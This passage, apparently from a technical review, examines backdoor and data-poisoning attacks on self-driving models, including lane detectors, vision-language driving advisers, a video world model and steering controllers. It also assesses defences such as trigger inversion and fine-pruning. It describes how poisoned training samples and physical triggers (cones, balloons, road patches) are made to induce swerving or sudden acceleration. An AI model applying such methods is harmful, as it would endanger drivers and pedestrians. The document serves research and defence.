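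Neither the paper, its appendix nor the accompanying video page by Han, Xu and colleagues gives speeds or the number of runs. For each of two sites, the video page lists one clip of a model without a backdoor and one of the backdoored model. If the cones were in place for both, the comparison is good evidence that the backdoor caused the wrong turn.

A few clips cannot show how often the attack works. If it succeeds in 20% of runs, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so a researcher could easily film a crash even if the attack usually fails.

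### 180 runs in a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues counted their test runs, which used a JetBot, a small robot built around an NVIDIA computer, on a straight stretch of road in an indoor sandbox. A backdoored LaneATT model detected the lane boundaries, and a simple program kept the robot midway between them at 1 km/h.

The researchers placed mud stickers at random positions on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. The five stickers were A4-sized and had different patterns. An attack succeeded if the robot left its lane in either direction.

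They repeated each test 20 times with a level camera, with the camera tilted down 30°, and with a level camera in brighter light. The table shows their percentages as counts and adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples.

| Set-up | Left the lane, no trigger | Left the lane, mud stickers | Left the lane, dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera | 1 of 20 (1–24%) | 19 of 20 (76–99%) | 17 of 20 (64–95%) |
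| Camera tilted down | 1 of 20 (1–24%) | 18 of 20 (70–97%) | 17 of 20 (64–95%) |
| Brighter light | 2 of 20 (3–30%) | 18 of 20 (70–97%) | 15 of 20 (53–89%) |
| All runs | 4 of 60 (3–16%) | 55 of 60 (82–96%) | 49 of 60 (70–89%) |

The mud and the dirt clearly made the robot leave its lane more often. The smaller differences, including the one between the stickers and the dirty lens, could be due to chance. Twenty runs are too few to show whether brighter light weakens the attack, and the light measured only about 1,000 lux, far dimmer than the sunny afternoons on which Wang and colleagues tested production cars.

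The intervals also understate the uncertainty about how the attack would work elsewhere, because they cover only repeats of the test with the same robot, model and stretch of road. With five stickers and 20 runs per set-up, each sticker was used in an average of only four runs. A second model trained on the same poisoned data might also behave differently.

Moving at well below walking pace, the robot left a straight lane in 4 of 60 runs without any trigger. The cause could be the simple steering program, the detector's difficulty with unfamiliar surroundings or accidental activation of the backdoor. A driver-assistance system with this failure rate would be unusable, so the robot poorly represents a car that normally holds its lane.

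### Mud and a model without a backdoor

Every sandbox run used the backdoored model. Adding stickers raised the share of runs in which the robot left its lane from 7% to 92%, but some of that increase may not be due to the backdoor. An A4 sheet is large on a road built for a small robot and could also have confused a LaneATT model without a backdoor.

On CULane images, however, Liao and colleagues' triggers barely affected detectors without a backdoor, so the backdoor probably caused most of the departures that occurred with stickers.

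The dirty-lens result is harder to attribute to the backdoor. In training, the trigger covered 900 pixels, or about 0.1% of a TuSimple image. If dirt on 10% of the lens obscured 10% of the picture, it would cover about 100 times as much as the trigger did. That much dirt could hide the lane markings from any detector.

Twenty runs with a clean model on the stickered road would have resolved most of this uncertainty. If the robot had left its lane in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the departure rate would have been 3% to 30%, far below the rate with the backdoored model.

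### Images from four closed roads

Liao and colleagues criticised the sandbox as unrealistic and used four closed roads instead. They collected 100 day and night images of two types of real cone that differed in shape and colour. A backdoored LaneATT model, trained to shift the lanes sideways by 60 pixels, had a success rate of 57% on these images and 62% on 50 images of real mud. They did not use the model's predictions to steer a vehicle.

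Two of the researchers are affiliated with a laboratory at the car maker Changan Automobile, but the detector was a research model rather than one from a production car.

It is unclear whether 57% is better than a model without a backdoor would have done, because Liao and colleagues don't report that baseline. If they counted points on the false lane, as in their dataset tests, the backdoor's contribution depends heavily on the baseline:

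| Assumed baseline | Where the figure comes from | Contribution of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Triggers that fail on TuSimple | 4 points |
| 47% | The two weakest triggers for LaneATT on CULane | 10 points |
| 32% or less | A very small mud trigger for LaneATT on CULane | At least 25 points |

The lowest baseline is the most plausible of these if the researchers used their CULane model and scored the new images the same way. But they don't say which dataset the model was trained on.

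They may also have used a different measure in the closed-road tests. Their dataset results have two decimal places, but the closed-road results are whole numbers that would fit simple counts, such as 57 of 100 images with cones and 31 of 50 with mud. If they counted images in which the whole lane moved as intended, a clean model might score close to zero, and the backdoor would account for nearly all of the 57% measured with cones.

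If the images were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 66% for the cones and 48% to 74% for the mud. Both intervals include 53%, so with the TuSimple baseline the results would be compatible with a backdoor that had no effect. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because images from the same road are similar.

We also can't tell how high the success rate could have been unless we know the model's accuracy on images of the same roads without cones. Liao and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to not retraining the model on images from these roads. When they edited the images to add rain, blur or an obstruction, the success rate fell to 45%, 48% and 49% respectively. These changes could have weakened the trigger, the lane detector or both.

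### From 1 to 100 km/h

A faster car has fewer frames in which to detect a trigger. The table assumes a camera that records 20 frames per second.

| | 1 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered per frame | 1.4 cm | 1.4 m |
| Trigger works over 5 m of road | 18 s, 360 frames | 0.18 s, about 4 frames |
| Trigger works over 20 m of road | 72 s, 1,440 frames | 0.72 s, about 14 frames |

The 5-metre case matches the earlier example of a 0.6-square-metre patch of mud, which works only between 10 and 5 metres away. To work from 25 metres, the patch would need to cover more than 9 square metres, filling most of the lane's width for nearly 3 metres along the road.

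Comparing the speeds directly exaggerates the difference, because everything in the sandbox is smaller. The width of the sandbox lane is not reported, but if it were, for example, a tenth of the width of a 3.6-metre motorway lane, the robot would cover 0.8 lane widths per second, compared with 7.7 for a car at 100 km/h. The car would then be about 10 times faster relative to its lane, rather than 100 times.

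Software that smooths the lane over several frames would make a brief error less harmful. Suppose each new frame contributes 20% to the lane position and the previous estimate contributes 80%. If a false lane is a distance d from the true one, the smoothed lane moves by

d × (1 − 0.8^n)

after n frames. That is 59% of d after 4 frames and 96% after 14. At the sandbox speed, the trigger would stay in view for so many frames that this smoothing would make almost no difference.

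Smoothing would not stop an attack that works only some of the time. If the detector drew the lane 60 pixels too far left in a random 57% of frames and correctly in the rest, the averaged lane would be about 34 pixels too far left. An average keeps part of the error, unlike a majority vote over sign readings.

### Limits on steering

A car cannot move sideways immediately, and driver-assistance software limits how sharply it may steer. According to *Safety*, a page of OpenPilot's documentation, the system needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move the car 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration a is constant, the distance moved in time t is

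s = ½ × a × t²

so a is about 2.5 metres per second squared. In 0.18 seconds, the car would move only 4 cm. Suppose the false lane then disappears and the car steers back just as hard. It would take another 0.18 seconds to stop drifting and would end up about 8 cm from its original line. A single small patch of mud is therefore unlikely to push a car out of its lane at 100 km/h.

A trigger that works over 20 metres is much more dangerous. The car would move 0.64 metres sideways in 0.72 seconds and would be 1.28 metres off its line by the time it stopped drifting. It touches the lane marking at 0.735 metres. These are worst-case figures because they assume that the software steers as hard as it can from the first false frame.

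Limits on how quickly sideways acceleration can change would slow the start of the swerve. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*, which summarises a standard for lane-keeping assistance, lists a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, changing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, the car takes 0.6 seconds to reach full sideways acceleration and moves only about 31 cm sideways in 0.72 seconds. But the same limits delay the correction, so the car could still cross the line after the false lane has disappeared.

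OpenPilot's limits are meant to give the driver time to react, but 0.9 seconds is less than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and Chen use as an average reaction time. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives a range from a fraction of a second in the best case to tens of seconds when the situation requires thought. A false lane that lasted a second or more could therefore take the car over the line before many drivers responded.

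Images taken from fixed positions cannot show how the car's own movement affects what happens next. A car that followed Han and colleagues' falsely annotated boundary would turn towards the cones, which could keep the trigger in view for longer. A car that can detect obstacles might also brake for the cones.

### Tests on production cars and in simulators

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a backdoored lane detector on a production car or in a closed-loop simulator, where the detector's output affects the images it receives next. Recent backdoor research has moved towards other kinds of driving model. *BadDreamer* (2026), for example, attacks a model that predicts future video frames, but makes no claim about closed-loop planners.

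Researchers have run such tests on lane detectors without backdoors. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test-time attack that shades the road so that patches of sunlight look like lane markings. The researchers connected three lane detectors to OpenPilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the attack made the simulated car leave its lane or commit a similar violation in up to 100% of runs. They then tested the attack on a miniature road and on a real car with a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, and the real car left its lane.

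A researcher could use the same simulator set-up to test a backdoor by replacing the detector with a poisoned version and driving past cones or mud at different speeds. Running both the poisoned detector and a clean one, with and without the trigger, would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the object. None of the three physical studies reports results for all four combinations.

| | Han and colleagues, 2022 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Liao and colleagues, 2025 |
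|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Baidu Apollo D-Kit and Weston ground vehicle | JetBot | Not reported |
| Site | Campus car park and road | Indoor sandbox, straight road | Four closed roads |
| Speed | Not reported | 1 km/h | Not reported |
| Trials | Not reported | 180 runs, 20 per condition | 100 images with cones, 50 with mud |
| Did the model steer? | Yes, at least in the ground vehicle | Yes | No |
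| Clean model for comparison | Video clips, no figures | None | None reported |
| Result | Ground vehicle turned the wrong way and hit trees | Left its lane in 55 of 60 runs with mud stickers, 49 of 60 with a dirty lens and 4 of 60 with neither | 57% success with cones, 62% with mud |

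## Roadside objects that trigger models which steer or plan

Some driving models turn camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path. A backdoor in such a model can change what the car does without first producing a false detection of a sign or lane boundary that other software could check. Much of the evidence comes from open-loop tests, in which the model runs on recorded or edited images and its mistakes don't affect the images that follow.

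In an early demonstration from 2018, attackers retrained a small network that steers a car in the Udacity driving simulator. They made it turn slightly right whenever a billboard with a particular picture stood at the roadside. The network's steering error stayed at 0.018 on ordinary images. With the billboard in sight, the error rose to 0.393, and the simulated car drifted off the track.

The error is a sum of squared differences between predicted and correct steering values, which run from −1 to 1. If the reported 0.393 is instead an average per image, the typical error is √0.393 ≈ 0.63, far more than a slight turn. The results don't include the number of runs or the error for a network without the backdoor facing the same billboard.

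### Balloons, cones and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In some experimental driving systems, it chooses a general action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and a conventional planner works out the steering and speed. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in two general-purpose vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. In their attack, BadVLMDriver, the attacker supplies the finished model and so controls its training completely.

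The triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. For each one, the researchers trained the models to recommend either sudden braking or sudden acceleration. They made the poisoned samples in two steps:

1. An image-editing model adds the object to a street scene, following an instruction such as "Add a traffic cone in the street".
2. The honest vision-language model describes a safe action for the edited scene, and a separate language model rewrites the answer to recommend the attacker's action instead.

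Rewriting each answer varies the wording. When the researchers used one fixed sentence instead, the model recommended the attacker's action on 35% to 83% of images without the trigger, depending on the trigger and the action.

They also paired every poisoned sample with the original image and the honest model's answer to it. Training minimises

α × (error on triggered images) + (1 − α) × (error on the originals)

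where α sets the balance between learning the backdoor and keeping normal behaviour. Without the originals, the model gave the attacker's answer to nearly every image. With them, values of α from 1/6 to 2/3 worked best.

The researchers used 3,000 street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, for training and another 1,000 for testing. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger for which the model recommended the attacker's action. The figure in brackets is the same share for images without the trigger.

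| Trigger | Accelerate, LLaVA-1.5 | Accelerate, MiniGPT-4 | Brake, LLaVA-1.5 | Brake, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6% (1.6%) | 66.8% (0.0%) | 89.3% (3.7%) | 74.2% (2.4%) |
| Balloon | 89.5% (1.1%) | 78.7% (0.0%) | 80.4% (0.3%) | 71.0% (2.9%) |
| Football | 65.2% (0.5%) | 66.4% (0.2%) | 70.5% (1.1%) | 67.4% (3.5%) |
| Rose | 70.1% (1.8%) | 60.7% (0.3%) | 67.6% (1.9%) | 57.1% (2.6%) |
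| Fire hydrant | 57.8% (2.1%) | 64.7% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.9%) | 65.2% (2.3%) |

The acceleration results are the clearer evidence of a backdoor. Ni and colleagues don't report how often a model without the backdoor recommends the same actions when the trigger is present. Such a model might well recommend braking hard for a football in the road, but it should almost never recommend accelerating towards one.

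The same editing program added the triggers to both the training and test images, so the models could have learned to recognise traces of the editing rather than the objects. A test on real photographs makes this less likely. LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 photographs of people holding balloons, some taken by the researchers and some found online. If the photographs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 85% to 96%.

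These backdoors would be hard to keep hidden in a car driven every day. Suppose the car queries the model once a second for two hours, or 7,200 times. At the balloon backdoor's false activation rate of 1.1%, it would receive about 79 recommendations to accelerate suddenly with no balloon in sight. Even with no false activations in 1,000 test images, the true rate could be 0.3%, or about 22 such recommendations over the same two hours. Ordinary cones and fire hydrants would also accidentally activate the backdoors that use them as triggers.

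Retraining may remove the backdoor too. Ni and colleagues retrained the football version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 clean samples from nuScenes's rear camera, and the attack's success rate fell to as low as zero. They argue that this defence is impractical for a company that relies on someone else's model, because it takes about as much effort as adapting a clean one. But 3,000 images is a small dataset for a car maker, and a company adapting a general-purpose model to its own cars would probably do that much training anyway.

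No real or simulated vehicle acted on the answers, so the 92% is the share of photographs that produced a dangerous sentence, which a planner might have rejected. Later work has tried other triggers on driving models of this type. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses reflections.

### A rider who disappears from the predicted future

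A video world model predicts how a scene will develop. In the system that *BadDreamer* attacks, the world model receives four camera frames and predicts the next four. A separate planning model uses the world model's internal representation of that future to choose a path for the car.

The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. To make a poisoned sample, the attacker edits the rider into the first four frames of a recorded sequence and leaves the next four, which have no rider, unchanged. The world model therefore learns to predict that a yellow rider will soon vanish. The attacker doesn't alter any annotations or records of how the car drove, and the planner trains only on clean data.

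This avoids the labelling problem that makes poisoning through customers' cars difficult, because the later frames of the video serve as the label. But an attacker would need to edit the stored video to create the sample, because a real rider sent past a car would still be there in the next frames.

In the table, "vanishes" means the rider is absent from all four predicted frames. The planned path counts as unsafe if it continues forward where the car should slow, yield or stop. The last two columns give the share of tests in which both happened.

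| Poisoning rate | Vanishes, rider in all four frames | Unsafe path, rider in all four frames | Both, rider in all four frames | Both, partial exposure included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 64.8% |

The last column combines sequences in which the rider appears in different numbers of frames, and *BadDreamer* gives no separate rates for one, two or three frames. Doubling the poisoning rate raised the combined success rate by 16 percentage points when the rider was in every frame, but by less than 4 when sequences with partial exposure also counted. This makes sense because every poisoned sequence showed the rider in all four frames. A rider who had just come out from behind a parked van would be less likely to set off the backdoor.

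The model without the backdoor both lost the rider and planned an unsafe path in 12.5% of the four-frame tests, compared with 86.2% for the backdoored model, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 percentage points. The number of sequences tested is unclear. Most of the four-frame percentages fit 80 sequences (69 of 80 is 86.25%), but the paper's appendix lists only 28 triggered validation sequences for the 5% setting. With 80 sequences, the confidence interval for the backdoored model's combined rate would be about 77% to 92%, still far above 12.5%.

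The definition of an unsafe path also needs careful reading. *BadDreamer* counts a path as continuing forward if its final point is at least 1.0 ahead, presumably in metres. A car braking properly from 50 km/h would travel much further than that before stopping. If the researchers had applied this rule alone to cars at normal speeds, the honest model should have failed far more than 17.5% of the time. They may have used mostly slow scenes or applied another condition that they don't describe.

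Similar road users also set off the backdoor. The combined rate was 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle, about two to two and a half times the clean model's rate for the yellow rider. The trigger would be common in a city where a delivery company dresses its riders in yellow. Because the person in danger is also the trigger, an attacker who wanted to use the backdoor deliberately would have to send someone towards the car. Otherwise, it would endanger whichever riders happened to meet an affected car.

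The researchers inserted all the riders in these tests digitally and did not measure collisions. One of their illustrations shows only predicted paths, in which the planner without the backdoor steers left around the rider and the backdoored one continues straight into a collision.

### Erasing a car or inventing a road

Semantic segmentation gives a planner a pixel-by-pixel map of the scene, and earlier backdoors for it mostly made objects disappear into the background. *Poisoning the Pixels* describes a wider range of errors, and each could have a different effect on a car that relies on the map:

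| Error | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object becomes another object | Pedestrian labelled as a car | The planner predicts the wrong movement |
| Object becomes background | Car labelled as road | The planner drives into it |
| Background becomes an object | Empty road labelled as a vehicle | The car brakes for nothing |
| Background becomes other background | Pavement labelled as road | The planner treats the pavement as drivable |

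The attacker can restrict the error to one object, such as the only car with a sticker, or add a condition. A backdoor might erase a car only if it has the sticker and is red. Tests that use a blue car with the sticker, or a red car without it, would miss the backdoor.

The attacker in *Poisoning the Pixels* can change some of the training images and their pixel labels but cannot see the victim's model. They train a substitute model on similar data and use it to search for an effective trigger. They also use it to choose which class to mislabel and which false label to give it, because a network learns the false label more easily when it already represents the two classes similarly. The trigger can be a printed patch or sticker.

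Attack success on segmentation is measured in mislabelled pixels or objects, not driving errors. If the model labels a parked car as road but lidar detects it, the self-driving car may still stop. Mislabelling pavement as road could be harder to catch, since both look flat in a lidar scan apart from the kerb.

### Road patches and a controller that overreacts

A backdoor can also sit in the last step of the driving chain, after perception and planning have finished. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, attack the controller that turns the car's distance from the lane centre into a steering command. One common type calculates

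u = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of past e) × T + K_d × (change in e) / T

where u is the steering command, e is the distance from the lane centre and T is the time between readings. Developers can tune the three constants, K_p, K_i and K_d, on recorded drives. The attacker makes small changes to those recordings so that the tuning produces constants that work normally but amplify one rhythm of side-to-side movement, much as a child's swing responds to pushes at the right interval.

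The attacker supplies the rhythm by placing patches along the road at regular intervals. Each patch makes the lane detector, which has no backdoor, misjudge the lane centre. A car travelling at speed v past patches a distance d apart gets v / d pushes a second. Patches 20 metres apart would push a car once a second at 72 km/h but only once every two seconds at 36 km/h, so the spacing works only for cars near the speed the attacker expected.

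In the CARLA simulator, the backdoored car crossed the lane line by 62% of its width with one type of controller and by 43% with another. Without the backdoor, the figure was 0% with both controllers, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to make the car without the backdoor touch the line.

Comparing distances is fairer. The car was 2.09 metres wide and touched the line after moving 0.755 metres sideways. With 62% of its width over the line, it had moved 0.755 + 0.62 × 2.09 ≈ 2.05 metres, or 2.7 times as far as the car without the backdoor. For the second controller, the ratio is 2.2. The backdoor therefore makes a moderate test-time attack much worse, but it still needs patches that can fool a clean lane detector. The lane-keeping results also seem to come from adding the oscillation directly to the lane-position reading,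 so the patches may not have been tested.

The trigger can instead be the way a nearby car moves. Burbano and colleagues caused crashes in simulation and between small robots by making a nearby vehicle speed up and slow down in a set rhythm. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated driving agents to respond dangerously to other vehicles' movements, for example by turning sharply left when two cars overtook together.

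### Acceleration, swerving and failure to brake

| Backdoored model | Roadside trigger | Induced behaviour | What the test measured | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network | Billboard | Right turn | Steering error, and the car leaving the track | Yes, in simulation |
| Vision-language model | Balloon, cone and others | Sudden acceleration or braking | Written advice for single images | No |
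| World model with a planner | Yellow rider | Failure to yield | Predicted path | No |
| Lane-keeping controller | Repeated road patches | Widening swerve | Distance over the lane line | Yes, in simulation |

Failure to brake is nearly as dangerous as sudden acceleration. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 16 metres to stop. If the system holds its speed, a supervising driver has 1 second to start braking and still stop in time. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the driver has about 0.6 seconds. Without braking, the car would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h in the first case and 70 km/h in the second.

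Both limits are well below the 2.5 seconds that Sato and Chen use as an average reaction time. A driver can feel the car accelerate, but a car that holds its speed seems normal until it should have slowed down. The controller's swerve builds up over several oscillations, so an attentive driver has a better chance of taking over. Sudden braking mainly endangers the people in the car and anyone following closely.

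The evidence about driving is weakest for the two largest models. In a closed-loop test, a car that followed one bad recommendation would receive new images a moment later, and the model's next answer could correct or repeat the mistake. A balloon or rider stays in view as the car approaches, which favours the attacker, but it also looks larger and may fall outside the range of sizes used to train the backdoor. A separate emergency-braking system could also intervene, but neither the balloon study nor *BadDreamer* included one.

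## Finding and removing backdoors in sign and lane models

A developer can counter a backdoor by inspecting the training data, testing the trained model, repairing it, or screening images while the car drives. Researchers have tried all four on sign recognition. For lane detectors, the test results for defenses come from the people who designed the attacks. Liao and colleagues used general image checks because they knew of no method made for detecting lane backdoors.

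### Inspecting the training data

In a falsely annotated lane image, the marked boundary does not follow the road, so a developer can find the error without knowing the trigger. For example, the developer can pay a second firm to re-annotate some of the images, then use software to measure the distance between the two sets of lines. Honest annotators should differ by a few pixels, whereas the false boundary in the cone attack veers into the next lane.

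The smallest version of that attack altered 20 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the developer must re-annotate a share p of the set such that

1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.95

which gives p ≈ 14%, or about 500 images. That is affordable, but the developer also has to check whether the mismatched images have anything in common, such as two cones.

A lane detector trained on data from another source could check every image with less effort. Cones should have little effect on its output, since in Han and colleagues' tests on images with cones, detectors without a backdoor got the lane's direction wrong by only about 1° to 4° on average. It would raise false alarms on unfamiliar roads, so people would still have to review the worst mismatches. None of the lane studies tried this check.

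Both checks have to use the images at the size the network receives, or they will miss the cone images that change when software shrinks them. The developer controls the training software and can save the resized images it produces, although Han and colleagues argue that annotation firms will in practice inspect the originals, because resizing is usually built into that software. A median filter can leave the cones visible, so it cannot replace checking the resized images. Han and colleagues also suggest cropping or rotating images at random before shrinking them, so that the software picks different pixels, but they did not test this.

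Looking for signs of image editing is less reliable. The best of the three forensic programs that Liao and colleagues tried flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned CULane images and 36% of its poisoned TuSimple images. All three programs were over 90% accurate on clean images, so they may have wrongly flagged up to 10% of them. The table applies the 59% detection rate and an assumed 10% false-alarm rate to CULane's 88,880 training images.

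| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,271 | 7,999 | 40% |
| 1% | 527 | 8,799 | 6% |

Even the second case would help a reviewer, who would find about six poisoned images in every 100 flagged, compared with one in every 100 chosen at random. But the same program flagged under 3% of DBALD's images, which may be a lower rate than for clean images.

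Liao and colleagues also gave 100 poisoned images to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and asked it to find visual anomalies. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. They don't report how often it flagged clean images, so even the 6% may not mean it can spot the trigger. Asking for anomalies was also a poor way to find the trigger, because a cone on a road is not an anomaly. The model might do better if the developer drew the annotated lanes on each image and asked it whether they matched the road.

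Digital signatures on datasets cannot stop a malicious supplier from adding poisoned images, but they can help developers trace those images to the supplier. If suppliers sign every batch, a developer who finds one poisoned image can remove all of that supplier's data and retrain the model.

### Searching a sign model for its trigger

A company that buys a finished model may never see the training data. IARPA's TrojAI programme therefore focused on testing models after training. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to do this.

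Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it on any images. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the tester has a reference set of similar models. Its accuracy falls sharply on large models, where the backdoor's effect on the parameters is too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find a pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions. These conclusions cover models ranging from image classifiers to language models, so they don't measure how well either method works on sign models in particular.

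Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known form of trigger inversion. It relies on a backdoor creating a shortcut to one class. Getting a network to classify any sign as a 20 km/h limit normally takes large changes to the image, but if the network has the white-block backdoor, it takes only a few pixels.

For each class t, the method searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of a clean image x:

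x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

It adjusts both to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

averaged over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t, whatever they showed before. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance.

On GTSRB this takes 43 searches, one per class. Suppose the masks for most classes cover around 100 pixels, with a median deviation of 10 from that figure, while the mask for "20 km/h" covers 9. Neural Cleanse multiplies the median deviation by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly score for the small mask is then (100 − 9) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 6.1, well above the usual cut-off of 2.

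The method assumes that one trigger sends every class to the same label, but in the targeted version of the 2017 stop-sign attack, the sticker had to turn only stop signs into speed-limit signs. A pattern that also converts warning signs might have to be large. The defender could search each pair of classes separately, but on GTSRB that means 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches. The untargeted version used random wrong labels, so no single class would stand out. The attacked detector also had only three classes, too few to establish a normal mask size.

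Li and colleagues also note that Neural Cleanse becomes less effective when the trigger is large or complicated, and that its search can take several days. A sticky note covers about 1% of a cropped sign, so it is at least small enough for the method.

A search for a backdoor's trigger may find a pattern other than the attacker's. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes an experiment with a 3 × 3 trigger on small photographs, in which repeated searches from different random starting points found a continuous range of patterns that all activated the backdoor. This range makes a backdoor easier to detect, because the search can succeed by finding any of the patterns, but harder to remove, because a network retrained to ignore one may still respond to others.

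A small pattern also does not prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from data nobody has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass. Someone could exploit such a shortcut in a sign classifier much like a planted one, so a developer would still want to fix it. But finding the pattern would be weak evidence that a supplier had been dishonest.

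### Searching a lane detector

Neural Cleanse can try every class in a sign model because there are few of them. A lane detector outputs the positions of many points, which an attacker could shift by any distance or along any curve. Han and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse does not apply to lane detection. They say the same of STRIP, which blends an incoming image with several clean ones and flags it if the predicted class hardly changes.

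Their conclusion is a little too broad. Many lane detectors decide whether each boundary exists, so a defender could search for a small pattern that makes the detector mark every boundary as absent. This would directly test for the disappearance attack, but not for attacks that shift or rotate the lane.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, developed a search for models with continuous outputs, called DRMGuard. They tested it on models that estimate where a person is looking or how their head is turned. It does not need a list of possible targets. Instead, it trains a generator to make small changes to clean images x₁ to x_N, producing altered images x₁′ to x_N′, and minimises

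(λ₁ / d) · Σⱼ σ²(fⱼ(x₁′), …, fⱼ(x_N′)) + (average size of the change) + λ₂ · r

Here fⱼ is the j-th of the model's d outputs and σ² is its variance over the images. If a small change makes the model produce the same output for every face, the variance is close to zero and the model probably has a backdoor. The last term, r, is based on Du and colleagues' observation that, in the backdoored models they examined, the angles between internal features and output weights varied less than a tenth as much on triggered images as on clean ones.

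DRMGuard did much better than versions of Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and two other classifier defences that the researchers had adapted for continuous outputs. However, it assumes that the attacker wants one fixed output, and most lane attacks don't produce one. If the trigger shifts the predicted lane by 60 pixels, for example, the model still distinguishes left-hand from right-hand bends but puts them in the wrong place. Its outputs vary about as much as they would without the trigger, so DRMGuard's search would have no drop in variation to detect.

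A lane version could search for a pattern that shifts the predicted lanes by the same amount in every image. The shift would also have to be large, because otherwise the best solution would be a pattern that changes nothing and gives a constant shift of zero. This is a conjecture, and the search might fail on triggers with no fixed shape, such as scattered mud.

### Repairing the stop-sign detector

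A developer can also try to repair a model without first confirming that it has a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets neurons that respond to the sticker but stay idle on clean signs. The developer runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removes them one by one, starting with the least active. When accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit, the developer stops and retrains the remaining network on clean data.

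They rebuilt the untargeted sticky-note attack by adding a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of the final training set was poisoned. The backdoored detector had a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 99.2%. They define success as

1 − (accuracy on stickered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

which counts every extra error on stickered signs, whatever its cause. The table gives their results for this attack and for one by an attacker who expects pruning. The unrepaired success rate appears there as 99.1%.

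| Repair | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Success, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware attack | Success, pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 99.1% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| Retraining only | 85.7% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 41.9% |
| Pruning and retraining | 87.3% | 28.8% | 87.4% | 36.6% |

When the results are converted back into accuracy, the detector read under 1% of stickered signs correctly after the ordinary attack. Fine-pruning raised this to 87.3% × (1 − 0.288), or about 62%, but the repaired detector was still much more likely to misread a stickered sign than a clean one.

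Some of the remaining 28.8% is probably not due to the backdoor. In the 2017 experiments, the yellow square lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor from 90% to 82%, a success score of about 9% by this definition. The two studies trained different networks, so this is only a rough baseline.

Retraining alone did little against the ordinary attack because it hardly changes neurons that are inactive on clean images. The pruning-aware attacker avoids pruning by forcing the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate, leaving inactive ones for the defender to prune. Retraining changes those active neurons, which weakens the backdoor. Combining pruning with retraining works reasonably well against both attackers.

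The defender has no stickered images to test with, so they cannot tell whether the attack's success rate is now 29% or still 92%. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee that the repair would remove a cleverer attacker's backdoor. Eight years later, Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem and say that some of the backdoor may remain after any repair.

### Repairing lane detectors

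The lane studies used the same tools with less success. Zhang and colleagues used clean data to retrain a LaneATT model that had the BadLANE backdoor. The attack success rate fell by 3.45% after 25 passes over the data and by 7.41% after 50. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but the final rate was about 87% in either case. Liao and colleagues retrained their own LaneATT model for 50 passes, and the DBALD attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 63.7%.

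Both scores include points that a model without a backdoor would also get. If the baseline for BadLANE is about 53%, retraining left roughly four-fifths of the backdoor's effect. For DBALD, with a baseline of at most 32%, retraining left at least three-quarters. The two results are therefore closer than they look from the raw scores, and neither model was safe to use after retraining.

Pruning failed more clearly. The next table shows what happened as Zhang and colleagues removed neurons from a layer of 512.

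| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 75 | 90.4% | 92.3% |
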